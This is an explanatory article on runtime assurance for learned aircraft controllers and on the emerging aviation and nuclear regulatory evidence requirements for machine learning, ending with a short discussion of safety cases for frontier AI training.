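Auto GCAS is less separate from the rest of its aircraft than a reactor's protection system should be. After a crash in Taiwan, a former F-16 instructor explained in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system relies on data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that runs the monitor and fallback on a separate chip from the complex controller.

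### Sensors, safe states and switching

The monitor's decisions can be no better than its measurements. If the altimeter in the pull-up example could read 30 metres too high, the monitor would have to trigger the pull-up at a reading 30 metres higher. Engineers can set such a margin only if they can establish an upper limit on the error. If the taxiing network TaxiNet misjudged the aircraft's position by 3 metres and the monitor used the same estimate, an aircraft 3 metres off the centreline could appear to be on it. The monitor therefore needs an independent measurement of position.

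A fallback can also cause an accident by acting on a false reading. With faulty navigation data, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it doesn't activate when it detects a failure in a system it relies on. The pilot then flies without its protection.

The fallback also needs a safe state that it can reach. An airliner can't stop in mid-air the way a car can stop on a road, so its fallback might enter a holding circle, which is safe only while the fuel lasts and other aircraft stay clear. Avoiding one hazard can also conflict with avoiding another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might enter a forbidden area to avoid hitting the ground.

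Near the edge of the safe set, the system may switch rapidly between the unverified controller and the fallback. In the pull-up example, the fallback raises the nose, the aircraft re-enters the safe set, and the unverified controller immediately pushes the nose down again. This *chatter* wears out actuators and gives passengers a rough ride. One remedy is to leave the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, ends its manoeuvre only when the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

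Another remedy is to adjust the command gradually. Ignoring the delay, let m = h − v²/(2a) be the height to spare, and require that m never shrink faster than m metres per second. If w is the downward acceleration, then m' = −v(1 + w/a), so the requirement becomes

v(1 + w/a) ≤ m

At v = 100 and a = 20, a spare height of 100 metres allows the controller to hold its descent speed but not increase it. At 50 metres, the filter requires at least half of the full pull-up, and at zero it requires the full pull-up. The drawback is that the filter intervenes earlier than a simple switch would. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters of this type eliminate chatter, while Jäger and colleagues say that they introduce it. The equations here give a smooth command, but delays and sampling could still make the command oscillate in a real system.

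Runtime assurance doesn't make the unverified controller perform its task well. If a network kept putting the aircraft into dives, it would trigger one recovery after another, and the aircraft would stay above its minimum height without reaching its destination. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. This matters most when the task requires crossing the monitor's limit. For example, Auto GCAS must not activate during landings, so the pilot has to fly safely without it near the runway.

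## What evidence do regulators accept for learned systems?

As of autumn 2026, neither aviation nor nuclear regulators have adopted a standard set of evidence for learned controllers. The most detailed proposal, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), asks manufacturers to show that their training data match the conditions of use and that the network performs well on data not used in training. The proposal is still a draft, as is the industry standard that would fill in the details. Both at first exclude functions whose failure would be most dangerous, so they would not yet cover a neural network that alone controls an airliner's pitch.

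### Rules in force and drafts

EASA is writing its rules in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets general requirements for high-risk AI. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, puts generic requirements first, followed by changes to existing regulations on airworthiness, air traffic control and other areas. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 covers the first part, and the second needs its own proposal. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled consultation on the second part for early 2026, but the proposal was not on the list of recent AI work that EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

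| Document | What it covers | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness rules | All aircraft systems, learned or not | In force |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI in general | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in |
| NPA 2025-07 | Generic requirements for AI in aviation | Draft from November 2025, decision planned for 2027 |
| Second EASA proposal | Changes to existing aviation regulations | Planned for early 2026, absent from the September list |
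| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance on AI that assists or works with people | Published in March 2024, not binding |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Draft from June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing learned components | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles and plans | Published in 2024, not binding |

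### What EASA proposes

EASA classifies AI by its relationship to the people using it. Level 1 AI helps a person gather information or make a decision. Level 2 AI can decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A learned pitch controller on an airliner would probably count as Level 2. But a pilot can't check commands that change many times a second, so the pilot would provide oversight by noticing when the aircraft flies abnormally and switching the controller off.

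The proposal allows supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in data without known answers. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it does not permit learning during operation. Engineers must retrain the system offline and introduce each update as a controlled change. This seems to rule out neural networks that adapt in flight, including those with a stability proof.

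Manufacturers would have to define an *operational domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and show that their data represent it. They would also have to trace where the data came from, keep the training and test sets independent, and monitor the system in service. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the operating conditions.

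EASA wants data to be both representative and complete, and these are different requirements. Suppose one in 10,000 of the pictures a taxiing network receives in service shows snow at dusk. A random sample of 10,000 pictures is representative, since each condition appears about as often as it does in service. But the sample has a 37 percent chance of containing no snow at dusk, so it may not be complete. Engineers can add such pictures deliberately, but only for conditions they have thought of.

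The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. The second demand is easier to meet. Verification tools can prove that an ACAS Xu network never gives a particular advisory in specified encounters, but the proof doesn't show why the network gives the advisories it does.

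### How MLEAP tested the evidence

EASA's guidance asks for evidence that nobody was sure how to produce, so the agency commissioned *MLEAP*, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. They tested the available methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks. The final report appeared in May 2024.

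One requirement is evidence of *generalisation*, meaning that the network does about as well on new data as on its training data. The difference between its two error rates is the generalisation gap, and mathematicians can prove upper limits on it. The simplest limit counts the networks that training could have produced. If there are H of them, and engineers draw n training examples independently from the conditions of use, then with 95 percent confidence the gap is at most

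√((ln H + 3)/(2n))

An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 adjustable numbers. If each takes 32 bits, ln H is about 295,000. With a million examples, the limit on the gap is 38 percentage points, and lowering it to one point takes about 1.5 billion examples. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, the limit with a million examples is about 3,900 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

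The MLEAP project found a similar pattern with more refined limits, which were precise enough to support the test results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep networks.

Testing on a separate data set requires far fewer examples. The 18,000 or so that gave a margin of one percentage point under Hoeffding's inequality are enough here too, however large the network is. But the test data must have played no part in training. If engineers correct the errors that a test reveals and then repeat the test on the same data, the result will look better than it should. Keeping the data sets independent, as EASA proposes, guards against this.

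The researchers also warn that 95 percent accuracy means little until engineers know how the errors in the other 5 percent of cases are distributed. In a control loop, for instance, it matters whether the errors are all in the same direction, as the taxiing example showed.

The researchers had less success with data completeness. They identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative, but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. Every method needed experts to interpret its results. The most useful approach was to specify the data from the intended operating conditions, then use the trained network's errors to find what was missing.

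EASA also asks for *stability*, meaning that small changes in a trained network's ordinary inputs cause only small changes in its output. This differs from the stability of a control loop. For example, a network that always commands zero is stable in EASA's sense, but the loop in the worked example would diverge if that network controlled it. *Robustness* is the same idea as EASA's stability, applied to unusual or hostile inputs.

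The researchers judged which kinds of evidence suit each property:

| What engineers want to show | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the training data give a similar network | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Small changes in the input give a similar output | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| The network copes with rare conditions | Only for specific scenarios | Suitable | In combination with statistics |
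| The system can't reach certain states | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |

Formal methods can mostly prove robustness only near particular inputs, except for networks with few input variables, such as those for ACAS Xu. The researchers therefore recommend combining methods. The comparison omits Lyapunov proofs, which engineers would also need if the network controlled an unstable plant.

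### Formal methods in the ForMuLA project

EASA had already tried formal methods with Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, in a project called ForMuLA, whose report came out in April 2023. They applied the methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, so that maintenance crews know when to replace it. The team checked the network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended, and used statistical methods alongside the formal ones to assess the data.

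A stability property for such a network might require that a sensor error of up to 1 percent never changes the predicted life by more than ten hours. Engineers can also specify physical common sense, such as that the predicted life should not get longer if the vibration rises and everything else stays the same. Both properties compare two runs of the network, so a verifier can join two copies of it and search for inputs that violate the property.

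EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's certification objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks and more inputs. The project was a useful demonstration on an industrial component, but the bearing estimator is an easier case than a flight controller. The estimator's output goes to people on the ground and doesn't affect its next input, so the team didn't have to analyse a closed loop.

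### The unpublished industry standard

DO-178C requires engineers to trace code back to requirements, which they can't do for individual weights. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International (US) and EUROCAE (Europe) has been writing a standard to fill this gap, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot unresolved. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

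The presentation describes a first issue that covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service. The ACAS Xu networks learned this way, from a table of correct scores. The agents that flew the X-62A fighter used reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. EUROCAE plans a report for June 2027 on what reinforcement learning would require.

The draft also excludes components whose errors could do the most harm. Aircraft engineers give each component a development assurance level from A, for errors that could be catastrophic, down to E, for errors with no effect on safety. The first issue covers nothing above level C, the level for failures that significantly reduce safety margins. A pitch controller whose errors could destroy the aircraft would need level A.

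A component's assurance level depends partly on the system around it. If runtime assurance kept the network's worst commands from causing more than level C harm, engineers might be able to use the standard for the network and develop the monitor and fallback to level A. They would then have to show that no single cause could make both the network and the fallback fail.

### The FAA's position

The FAA has published no equivalent of EASA's proposal. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles but gives no dates for adopting AI, according to Weitering (2024) in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. In its roadmap, EASA expects AI to assist pilots and work with them this decade, and expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

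The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which no longer changes once in service, from *learning* AI, which does. In slides from 2024, the FAA describes learned AI as a deterministic algorithm and states that it wants to use existing regulation as far as possible. Learning AI may need new regulations, such as requirements for continuous monitoring or repeated certification, according to the parts of the FAA's roadmap quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* (Military & Aerospace Electronics). The FAA wants to gain experience first in experimental aircraft, for which it requires less assurance than for scheduled passenger flights.

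The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine learning research, says that traditional design assurance is not enough to establish that learned systems are safe. The FAA can still keep its existing rules, including its 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures, while accepting new kinds of evidence that the software contains no dangerous mistakes. It has yet to say which evidence would be enough for a critical function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a review of verification methods, also finds uncertainty about how to certify AI for flight control and collision avoidance.

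### Nuclear regulators

The NRC commissioned Southwest Research Institute to look for gaps in how its guidance covers AI, and published the results in 2024. Many gaps arose because the guidance assumes that a person does tasks, such as calculations or periodic tests, that an AI system might do instead. Filling these gaps would make the guidance apply to AI, but would not by itself settle what evidence is good enough.

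In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint, non-binding principles for AI. They advise developers to start from existing nuclear safety standards and to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. *Characterisation of AI*, from the British regulator ONR, goes into more detail on autonomy, changes over time and ways to deal with failures.

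ONR's limits on software already make it hard to justify a learned protection system. For a neural network without traceable requirements, ONR would probably accept a claim no better than about one failure in three demands, so the plant would have to rely on a second, conventional system for nearly all of its protection.

Operating nuclear plants mostly use AI for office work and maintenance. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, has a generative AI tool that searches the plant's technical documents, and other plants use machine learning to sort reports of equipment problems. These tools can mislead an engineer, but they don't move control rods. Even the learned model in the PUR-1 trial acted only through an auxiliary rod.

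AI companies and reactor developers also want language models to draft licensing documents, which can run to thousands of pages. In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, both specialists in safety-critical systems, argue against this. They say that licensing is a process of finding and analysing hazards, not of producing paperwork, and that language models can introduce subtle errors that reviewers miss. Developers of these tools reply that the AI only assembles existing information into a draft, which engineers check and correct.

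Human review is a reasonable safeguard against copying errors, but it doesn't answer the first objection. If a tool had drafted LaSalle's licensing documents and correctly copied the calculated decay ratio of 0.60, a reviewer comparing the draft with its source would have found nothing wrong. Someone would still have had to ask whether the calculation could be trusted, and engineers may be less likely to ask that if they no longer write the argument themselves.

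### Safety cases for AI training

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs for the most advanced AI models continue. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators already have to produce them. A safety case for a training run could draw mainly on simulation, by counting how often the model does something dangerous in artificial situations. Those counts would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in situations unlike the tests, or of how a later version behaves, since training keeps changing the model. Formal methods could help verify the conventional software around the model, for instance by proving that an access control program never grants a forbidden permission. They could not prove the model itself safe, because nobody has a precise definition of safe behaviour for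 such a broad system. Stability proofs would contribute least, because they need equations for whatever the model acts on, and no such equations exist for people or the internet.
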